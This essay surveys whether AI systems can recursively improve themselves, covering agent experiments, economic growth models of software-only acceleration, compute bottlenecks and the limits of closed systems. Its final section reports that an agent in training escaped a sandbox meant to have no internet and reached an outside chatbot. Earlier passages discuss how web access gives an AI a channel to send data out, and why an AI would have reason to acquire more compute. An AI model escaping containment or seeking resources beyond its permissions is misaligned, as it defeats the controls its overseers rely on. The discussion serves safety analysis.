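Yampolskiy requires that a system get better at improving itself, and a rising score alone does not meet that requirement. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) applies much the same test. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger improvement with the same resources. These gains must also continue across a sequence of systems.

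By this standard, the main AIDE² run does not qualify, even though its makers call it recursive self-improvement. Weco's human-built outer agent proposed every rewrite and stayed the same throughout. The research agents it rewrote got better at research tasks but did not take over the job of improving themselves.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate "ignition test", in which they put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final range in about 20 steps rather than 40, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to conclude that it was a better improver.

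*Hyperagents* reports a more positive result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took the improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They held each procedure fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grading agent. The median gain was 0 for the original procedure and 0.63 for the evolved ones. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave nearly the same gain, 0.62, while transferring only the task-solving agent gave 0.10. So the system had become better at making improvements as well as at its original tasks.

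The size of the difference is less certain because the initial grading agent again scored zero for answering in the wrong format, so part of the gain may come from correcting the format. In a longer experiment, the improvement procedure could keep changing for 200 iterations. Runs that began with an evolved system reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier improvements gave the system a head start, but the experiment did not establish that they led to a higher final level.

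Other results suggest that improvements to a harness can be less general than they look. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which *Dalek* cites, compared evolved harnesses with extra computation on each task. On a set of command-line tasks without unit tests to guide the agents, the original harness averaged 68.2%, the evolved harness 67.4%, and choosing the best of five independent attempts 72.3%. When a harness was evolved on some of the tasks and tested on others, the average gain was zero. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise found that fitting to the test tasks, or extra computation on each task, explained much of the gain in many settings.

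AIDE² partly answers this objection, since its agents worked within fixed budgets and did well on tasks that had not influenced their selection. But those budgets don't include the eight-day search that produced the agents. The kind of task also matters. Wang and colleagues found large gains on unfamiliar video games, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 when it could revise its memory, skills and tools during play. Those revisions were specific to each game, so they show that agents can adapt, but not that they get better at improving themselves.

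Repeatedly training a model's weights can also reach a plateau. *AnE* (2026) compared three ways of training a model that handles both images and text over several rounds. Repeating the same data soon stopped helping. Generating new questions with a larger model worked better for two rounds, but performance then fell. The paper's own method, Anchor Evolution, kept improving the model across the rounds, so the plateau depended on how the data changed rather than on a fixed limit of the model.

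The parts that people hold fixed may also limit how much a closed system can improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports the argument that current methods are too rigid because people write the improvement procedure in advance. *Hyperagents* loosened that restriction but kept its tests fixed, and a fixed test stops guiding improvement once an agent has solved everything in it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. It changes the objective only between stages so that scores within a stage remain comparable. Its coding agents beat those of an earlier system on two benchmarks. But unless something outside the system checks the evaluators, agents and evaluators could evolve together in ways that raise scores without improving the work.

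Nobody has yet shown a closed system getting better at making improvements with each generation. A convincing test would have to let each improved agent make the next, repeat the whole process several times, and compare the results with those of an improver that never changes. This would be expensive. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Srikanth and colleagues judged the extra runs needed to settle even their single comparison prohibitively expensive.

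## Whether a fixed supply of compute stops software improvement

Experiments have not settled whether the gains from self-improvement compound, so economists have used growth models to calculate whether progress in a software-only loop would speed up or slow down. The answer bears on premise 2 of the argument for control, that each kind of improvement runs out.

### The growth equation

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

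dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate some of one another's work, so economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of constant size adds the same amount to A every year, a shrinking percentage of the total.

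If the number of researchers stayed constant, percentage growth would slow down for any β above zero. With AI researchers the number doesn't stay constant, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Suppose a company's chips can run 10,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human one. If an improvement halves the compute that each of them needs, the same chips can run 20,000. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes this substitution by setting L equal to compute multiplied by A. With compute fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A varies as

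A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which crosses 1 at the same point.)

If λ = 1 and β = 0.8, then r is 1.25 and each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 46 months. If instead λ = 0.8 and β = 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, but the doublings continue indefinitely. With the same 6-month start, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take about 35 months in the accelerating case and about 10 years in the slowing one.

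Ord points out that nobody in the field seems to expect infinite progress in 46 months. In the accelerating example, the software is about 8,000 times as efficient as at the start after 13 doublings, which take some 39 months, and the next doubling should take less than a month. Progress can't keep to that schedule if training and testing a new model still takes two months. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time. He shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero, however large the gain per generation. Software efficiency may also have an upper limit, in which case it would level off as it got close.

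Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, where the proportional growth rate, log A, keeps rising as A grows. Jones's equation excludes this case because it allows only powers of A.

The equation is also limited because A measures only efficiency. Its AI researchers come to need less compute to run and grow more numerous, but they never become more intelligent. Ord regards the result as something like a lower bound, since an AI could also work on increasing its intelligence whenever that was more useful.

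### Estimates of r

Researchers can infer r from the growth rates of software and research effort. If software has improved by a steady percentage each year while research effort also grew steadily, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then, in the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort.

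*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI companies. It starts from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Research staff and the supply of chips have also grown roughly threefold a year, so r is about 1, which is the threshold.

The value of r depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model, and another of 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models. If research effort tripled each year in both cases, r would be about 2.1 on the first estimate and 0.8 on the second.

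Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied the same ratio, r, in a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, assuming that AI had already fully automated AI research. In a Forethought follow-up, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson judges that r is comfortably high enough for acceleration unless compute imposes a hard limit. A 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that returns to research may be high enough, but that the evidence was mixed across different kinds of software.

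The most recent estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), drops the assumption of complete automation. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The equation implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. In this model, AI progress lets the same chips do more work on the automated tasks and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

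Both effects have to be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. If the number of AI researchers grows but people's share of the tasks hardly shrinks, the work left to people slows everything else. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of chips is spread across more tasks and each gets less compute. In this model people always keep some of the tasks, but progress can keep accelerating if their share falls quickly.

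Tadepalli estimates a return for each effect, again with 1 as the threshold. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and gets 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he gets 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. The outcome depended mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest rate, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten.

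His model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and for training new models, and much of the dispute is about those.

### Compute as a second input

Researchers need to test their ideas, and tests of AI software use a lot of compute. To include this, economists replace L in the growth equation with a combined research input R, which depends on researchers L and compute C:

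R = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α (alpha) sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, like bus drivers and buses. Hiring more drivers helps only a little when the number of buses stays the same.

Suppose L and C both start at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5. If the number of researchers grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^(−0.5) shrinks to zero and R approaches 0.5^(−2) = 4. Even an unlimited supply of researchers can therefore only quadruple the research input. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ.

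| ρ | R with 100 times the researchers | R with a million times | R with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

A low ceiling would turn the accelerating example into a slowing one. With λ = 1, β = 0.8, ρ = −0.5 and a first doubling of 6 months, the second doubling takes nearly 8 months instead of 5.2, and a thousandfold improvement takes about 59 years instead of 35 months. Software keeps improving because a fixed research input still produces ideas, but at an ever slower rate. A company hoping for a thousandfold gain within a decade would find this hard to distinguish from stopping.

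Forethought reports that estimates of ρ for labour and physical capital in the wider economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The research organisation Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a fixed supply of compute would soon halt any acceleration. Davidson calculates that this value would cap software progress at about six times its present speed.

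Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research. Most of the figures measure what happens within about a year. Over longer periods, firms reorganise production around whichever input has become plentiful, and the estimates rise towards zero. The figures come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, but a software-only loop could change it by factors of thousands or millions. They also compare workforces that differ in size rather than ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher in a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times faster.

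He also considers a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible, because a very large number of researchers could do so much to choose better experiments, shrink them or stop them early. This is a judgement about a situation nobody has observed. But the formula has a related weakness, because its ceiling depends on the starting point. Someone who applied it to a laboratory with today's chips and a single slow programmer could wrongly conclude that no number of extra staff would ever make the laboratory more than four times as fast.

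Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the exact value in that range matters little with hundreds of AI researchers for each original researcher, but a great deal with a million. He therefore expects compute to hold back the later stages of an acceleration more than the early ones. He put the chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%.

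Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, the need for compute makes acceleration harder. Research input rises more slowly than the number of researchers, so r must exceed 1/α, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. If researchers and compute matter equally, that threshold is 2, which is higher than most of the estimates.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

The ceiling disappears if better software also reduces the compute that each experiment needs. When an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models at that level. Researchers and experiments would then both grow in proportion to A, so R would too, whatever the value of ρ. The growth equation would return to its simple form, and progress would accelerate whenever r exceeds 1.

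Forethought discusses the objection that experiments on models only as capable as last year's may teach researchers little about how to build next year's. If the only informative experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, better software doesn't let a laboratory run more of them, because it improves the models in the experiments and the largest models equally. A laboratory whose chips can run ten such experiments a year can still run only ten after its software becomes a hundred times better.

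Davidson replies that developers may be able to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. He adds that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. Algorithms still kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but it shows little about what happens when the supply of compute is fixed, because compute grew rapidly throughout that decade.

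Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers and compute can replace each other at AI companies. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. Wages rose over this period while the price of a unit of compute fell steeply. If companies can easily replace staff with compute, they should respond by using much more compute per employee. The size of the response gives the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

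Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they treated compute itself as the second input, which would mean that researchers could readily make up for a lack of compute. When they instead used the number of near-frontier experiments as the second input, they got −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

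The two answers differ because they use different units to measure the price of compute. Companies shifted their budgets from staff towards compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, which was falling, so companies were switching to the cheaper input. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising because the largest models were growing so fast. In that version, companies spent a rising share of their budgets on an input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

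The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio of research to training compute was constant but higher than a third, σ would not change, but if it rose or fell over the decade, both estimates could be off.

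The more favourable estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. With equal weights, that would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times the present research input, far above the ceilings implied by manufacturing figures. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also describes the evidence on compute as mixed, and says the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

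### Software gains that depend on scale

Compute could limit a software-only loop in another way, even if researchers could run all the experiments they wanted. In the growth models, software and training compute are usually interchangeable, so doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in 2025. As Cunningham and colleagues report, they found that algorithmic progress had made initial training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. Some of the best ideas of recent years therefore help mainly in large training runs.

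Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) · T

If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until someone provides more training compute. In this case a fixed supply of chips would stop capability from growing, although researchers could keep discovering algorithms that nobody had the chips to use.

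They also suggest why past data might exaggerate the problem. AI companies expected their computing clusters to keep growing, so they had little reason to look for ideas other than those that work well at large scale. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already put some effort into getting more out of small training runs. An AI that had to improve on fixed hardware might do the same and find gains that the companies have overlooked. Nobody knows how many such gains exist, because so few people have looked for them.

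### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the present feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more compute or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With r at about 1, research effort has to double to double software efficiency again. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points is enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more research productivity per point.

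Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI companies are to self-sustaining acceleration by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the threshold. The researchers conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

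They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point. The other numbers are no more certain. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, with all else in the calculation unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% and even the present feedback might be enough. Two of the economists involved call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

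*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a similar threshold, which depends on how the strength of the feedback compares with the rate at which research gets harder. Recent fast progress is also not much of a guide to whether a system has crossed this threshold, because a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can come from other sources, such as a company buying more chips.

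One experiment suggests that running more AI researchers adds less than the simple equation implies. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost levelled off once spending on a run reached the low thousands of dollars, while people kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' result comes from a single run. It fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly picks the fruit within its reach, and a hundred more robots of the same height would not reach any higher, but a taller robot would. By this comparison, the agents in a software-only loop would have to become more capable as well as more numerous.

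Acceleration might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve. If that part uses half the compute, reducing that to almost nothing can at most double the efficiency of the whole process. Progress then slows again until AI can improve the other part, and more chips would not remove this limit.

### The incentive to obtain more compute

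In the models where compute and researchers are complements, extra compute becomes more valuable as the number of AI researchers grows. With ρ = −0.5 and equal weights, doubling compute raises research input by 37% at the start, but by 100% once researchers are practically unlimited. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers waiting to run experiments would therefore gain far more from another cluster than a laboratory with a few hundred human staff would, so a successful software-only loop would create strong pressure to expand beyond software and acquire more compute.

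AI companies already respond to this pressure. Cunningham and colleagues include this response in a larger version of their model, where more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next model more capable. They expect this economic loop to be slower than the software one. But it can make up for weak feedback in software, because self-sustaining acceleration depends on the sum of the loops' strengths. People can also interrupt the economic loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

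In most of these models, improvement would slow without the extra compute, and capability would stop rising only under the extreme version of scale dependence. The company would then have a reason to seek more chips if it wanted faster progress, and so would an AI with a goal that faster progress would serve. But the equations include only the amount of compute, not who controls it.

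## Data, tests and feedback from outside the system

The growth models describe research as a product of researchers and compute. Research also needs data and a way to evaluate results, and an AI on a sealed computer has only the data and tests that its owners put there. As sceptics point out, such a system can never learn what it has no evidence of. How much this limits self-improvement depends on how much of the work of building a better AI requires new evidence.

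### Mahoney's limit on closed programs

Matt Mahoney, a programmer who works on data compression, stated the objection mathematically in 2008. He measured a program's information content by its Kolmogorov complexity. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on this kind of objection, defines the term as the size of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity because no much shorter program can reproduce it.

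Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* summarises Mahoney's result. Mahoney treats a goal as a rule that scores every output. A self-improving program, P₁, writes a program P₂ that is better at reaching the same goal, P₂ writes P₃, and so on without end. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n (O(log n)).

The limit arises because nothing enters the chain after the start. Anyone who has P₁ can recreate Pₙ by running the chain and stopping at the nth program. The only other thing they need is the number n, which takes about log₂ n binary digits to write down. Apart from some small terms,

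complexity of Pₙ ≤ complexity of P₁ + log₂ n

A million rounds of self-improvement would therefore add about 20 bits, and a billion rounds about 30.

On SL4, the mailing list where Mahoney presented his work, Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample to the stronger claim that no machine can output a machine more complex than itself. His machine makes a copy of itself with the model number in its memory raised by one, and each copy does the same. The descendants are all different, and there are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so some descendants must be more complex than the first machine. They are no more capable, though, because only their model number is longer.

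Mahoney's limit covers only chains that receive nothing from outside. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation in which agents work out how to improve without advice or an external test that selects among random changes. In a later message, he added that the agents must know their goal and how to test their progress towards it. He therefore did not count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement, though he thought he might count using computers to design faster computers.

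The limit still applies to a sealed computer if everything on it, including the language model and the tests, is treated as part of P₁. P₁ is then very large, since the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 480 billion bits. The limit restricts what later versions can add to P₁, but not how well they use what it already contains. Yampolskiy concludes that recursive self-improvement is possible in theory but could yield very little new knowledge. Mahoney (2025) writes in *The Future of AI* that he showed "even very simple programs can recursively self improve".

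### What a closed system can still gain

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs. *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, a LessWrong post, responds to a Twitter user's argument that complexity makes recursive self-improvement impossible. One commenter on the post gave the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero has almost the same complexity after one practice game as after 10²⁰, because the source code differs only in the number of games. But for anyone who wants to play Go today, the version with more practice would be far stronger.

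A better program can even be less complex. Another commenter compared two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other calculates a parabola from the ball's starting position and velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program contains less information and makes better predictions, so an AI that replaced stored measurements with a law would improve while becoming less complex.

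A system may also have evidence that it has not yet used. An AI that knows the axioms of mathematics has not proved every theorem that follows from them, and a faster successor could prove more. But the commenter who discussed AlphaZero concedes that no successor can work out how a coin landed if someone tossed it out of sight and told nobody.

Unlike the hidden coin, much of what an AI researcher wants to know can be learned by computation alone. A system that has the code, the data and enough compute can run the training to find out whether a new method lowers a model's error on a given set of data, so it can do this kind of research on a closed computer. It can't find out in the same way what people will ask next year's models to do, or how a new material behaves in a chip.

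### Changing the code and changing the resources

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* formally distinguishes an agent's freedom to change itself from the information it can consult. It models an information source as an oracle, which answers questions. If A is everything an agent can consult, C(A) is the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program could solve using A, given unlimited time and memory.

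Suppose an agent can rewrite its problem solver, its tests and the procedure that proposes changes any number of times. If these changes require only A, every task the agent learns to decide still belongs to C(A). This is because one fixed program with access to A could simulate every version of the agent and every rewrite, so the final version can't decide anything that program can't.

If the agent can also consult an outside source E, the limit becomes what A and E allow together. An agent that only forwards questions to E may then solve tasks it could not solve before, even though its code has not changed. In this theory, an agent cannot extend the limit by rewriting itself, however freely, but one new source of answers may extend it a great deal.

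In practice, however, the limit is very loose. Even with no outside source, C(A) includes every task that an ordinary computer could solve if it ran for long enough. An agent could become a million times faster, or store more answers for quick use, and still solve only tasks in that set. The theory therefore does not limit how much a closed system could improve at practical work.

A second result, closer to the sceptics' objection, is that no rule can give the right answer in both of two situations that look identical to a system but call for different answers. Synthetic data, which a system generates from what it already has, can't help, because it would be the same in both situations. The system needs a fact from outside, but it may not need a permanent connection. For example, if a person privately chooses one of two goals and the system can learn which only from that person, one truthful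 message is enough for it to pursue the goal without further contact.

### Benthall's case for hardware and data

Benthall, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argued that a system gains little by changing its own algorithms. He reasons that becoming more intelligent in any field includes becoming better at prediction, and he analyses prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D come in, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. Benthall finds four ways to predict better.

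- An agent can calculate the formula more accurately, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It would benefit from a better prior, but the prior is by definition whatever it did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to choose one.
- It can use better data, which has no upper limit, but to collect data it has to interact with the thing it wants to predict.

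He concludes that an agent trying to improve its predictions would mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which depend on its surroundings. If they become harder to obtain as the agent improves, its growth may be steady instead of explosive.

Benthall's argument describes where algorithmic improvement would end, but it doesn't establish how far today's systems are from that point. A perfect calculation over every possible hypothesis would take vastly more compute than anyone has, so practical systems rely on approximations, and better approximations can bring large gains. A better algorithm also gets more answers from the same hardware. The compute needed for a given level of capability is still falling, which suggests that AI is not close to Benthall's limits.

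Benthall's argument about data is stronger. An agent that has drawn every useful conclusion from its data needs more, and someone or something has to observe the world to supply it. He infers that a system cannot collect data purely autonomously. But the system does not have to collect the data itself. For example, a laboratory can measure a chip's temperature and send the AI a file.

### Where a system can check its own work

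An AI with plenty of data still has to tell which changes are improvements, and passing a test may be weak evidence. In an example from the relative-computability theory, a hidden rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a number. The result is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. A teacher who knows the rule gives the answers 0, 1 and 1 for the numbers 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary). The rule might select the last two digits, or only the third from last. Both fit all three answers, but for the number 1 (001), the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

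The question about 6 added nothing, because its answer followed from the other two. If the learner had asked about 1 instead, the three answers would have settled the rule for every number. A system's test results are therefore informative because of the possibilities they rule out, not because of how many tests it passes. No general procedure can find a sufficient set of questions for every family of programs, although people can often find one for a particular family.

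In the paper's experiments with larger rules, some learners stopped consulting the teacher once their predictions no longer changed. In one setting, 193 of 600 such learners stopped while their error rate was still above the 2% target.

Mathematics and code suit closed loops because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are correct. A proof checker can examine every line of a long proof in seconds, even if the proof took years to find. The checker needs no contact with the outside world, and a more capable AI can't make an invalid proof valid by writing it more persuasively.

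Tests of ordinary software give less certainty. A program can give the right output for a thousand inputs and still fail on the next one, or turn out not to be what users wanted. General intelligence is even harder to test. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two versions of itself if one is better at chess and the other at poker. He adds that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level, and that bugs too minor to affect performance may accumulate over many generations until the system misjudges its successors.

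Many tasks can only be judged by their results in the outside world. A new medicine has to help patients, and a sales plan has to attract customers. A closed system can use a simulation or a model of human preferences instead, but it then tends to improve its score by exploiting the substitute's errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A-Evolve-Training showed this problem when its internal score rose sharply but its outside leaderboard score hardly moved.

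AI research includes some tasks that a computer can score and others that need evidence from outside the system. Testing a faster training routine requires only a timer and a check that the results are the same. Judging whether the trained model gives good medical advice requires evidence from patients, and whether the model is safe may depend on situations that no tester has imagined. A closed loop is therefore likely to improve faster on the parts of AI research that computers can score, and its gains there are weak evidence of progress on the rest.

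### Self-generated tasks and learning from experience

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues showed that a language model can improve by solving programming problems it invents itself, when a computer can check its answers. As proposer, the model writes small problems that ask for a program's output given an input, a possible input given the output, or the program itself given examples. As solver, it tries to answer them. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers, and training rewards the solver for correct ones. The proposer gets no reward for problems that the solver always or never gets right, so the problems become harder as the solver improves.

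The resulting models did slightly better on average in coding and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of expert-written examples. The "zero" in the title refers only to this further training. The models had already learned from a huge body of human text, so their success shows that a system can get more ability out of what it has already learned, not that it could have started with nothing. The interpreter also limits what the method can teach, because it can check what a program does but contains no facts about chemistry or current events. Generating data without a good check can fail even sooner, as it did after two rounds in the *AnE* experiments.

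In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of good human data, and that human data can't contain discoveries people have not yet made. They expect the largest gains to come from agents that learn from long streams of their own actions and observations, with rewards based on consequences in the environment. A fitness assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

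The two approaches are closer than they appear. Silver and Sutton's examples include AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. This counts as experience in their sense, though it took place entirely inside computers. An AI can also get outside feedback without acting on the world itself. Silver and Sutton count a person's report of how a cake tasted as a grounded reward, but not an expert's judgment of the recipe alone. The AI can supply the recipe while people bake the cake, taste it and report back.

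The remaining disagreement is about which abilities matter most for building better AI. If they are mostly mathematics, programming and running training experiments, a closed system could improve a great deal by training on tasks it generates itself. But if a capable research AI also needs judgement about people, institutions and physical equipment, it will need evidence that a code interpreter cannot produce.

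### Stored copies, live feeds and experiments

An AI can get information from outside in three ways, which require different amounts of access. It can read a stored corpus, such as copies of web pages on a local disk. It can follow a live feed, which adds news, new scientific papers or instrument readings as they appear. Or it can run experiments, which means choosing a question and testing some part of the world to answer it.

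Reading a stored corpus gives an AI no influence over the people or machines that produced it. A live feed can be just as limited if data only flows inwards. But an AI that can search the live web for facts also has a channel through which it can act, because loading a page requires sending a request, and a request can carry data out or change something on another computer.

Experiments let a system choose what to find out, which a corpus or a feed cannot do. The relative-computability paper compared learners that waited for examples with learners that asked for them. The hidden rules depended on 8, 12 or 16 features, and in the hardest setting only 1% of the incoming examples came from the full range of cases. Learners that waited could prove they had found the whole rule in 4.83% of trials before reaching their limit, while those that asked succeeded every time, with one question per feature.

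Those learners started with a list of questions known to be enough to determine the answer, which scientists rarely have. Most work also doesn't require certainty. Learners that waited for examples but accepted an error rate of up to 2% could stop in 90.67% of trials, with an average error of about 0.3%. A good corpus might likewise be enough for most of an AI's purposes, with experiments needed only for rare cases the corpus doesn't cover.

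An AI can even have experiments done without controlling any equipment. It could ask a laboratory to test a material at three temperatures, and a technician could run the test, reject the request or suggest a safer test. This would be slower than giving the AI a robot, but the AI would still get the results of any test the technician ran.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a partial test of what happens when a company withdraws its AI systems' outside access. In late September, it paused tool-use training for its most capable models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent in training had escaped an environment meant to have no internet connection and reached an outside chatbot. The company had already cut many of its training systems' connections after an incident in July, but had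 kept some for measurement, logging and authentication. During the pause, it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in these services, and they found some in almost all of them.

Training resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, although OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models both restarted on 1 October. The models no longer had internet access. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it with a large, indexed collection of stored web pages and simulated online environments. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model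 training* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the change as a safety measure after a series of incidents.

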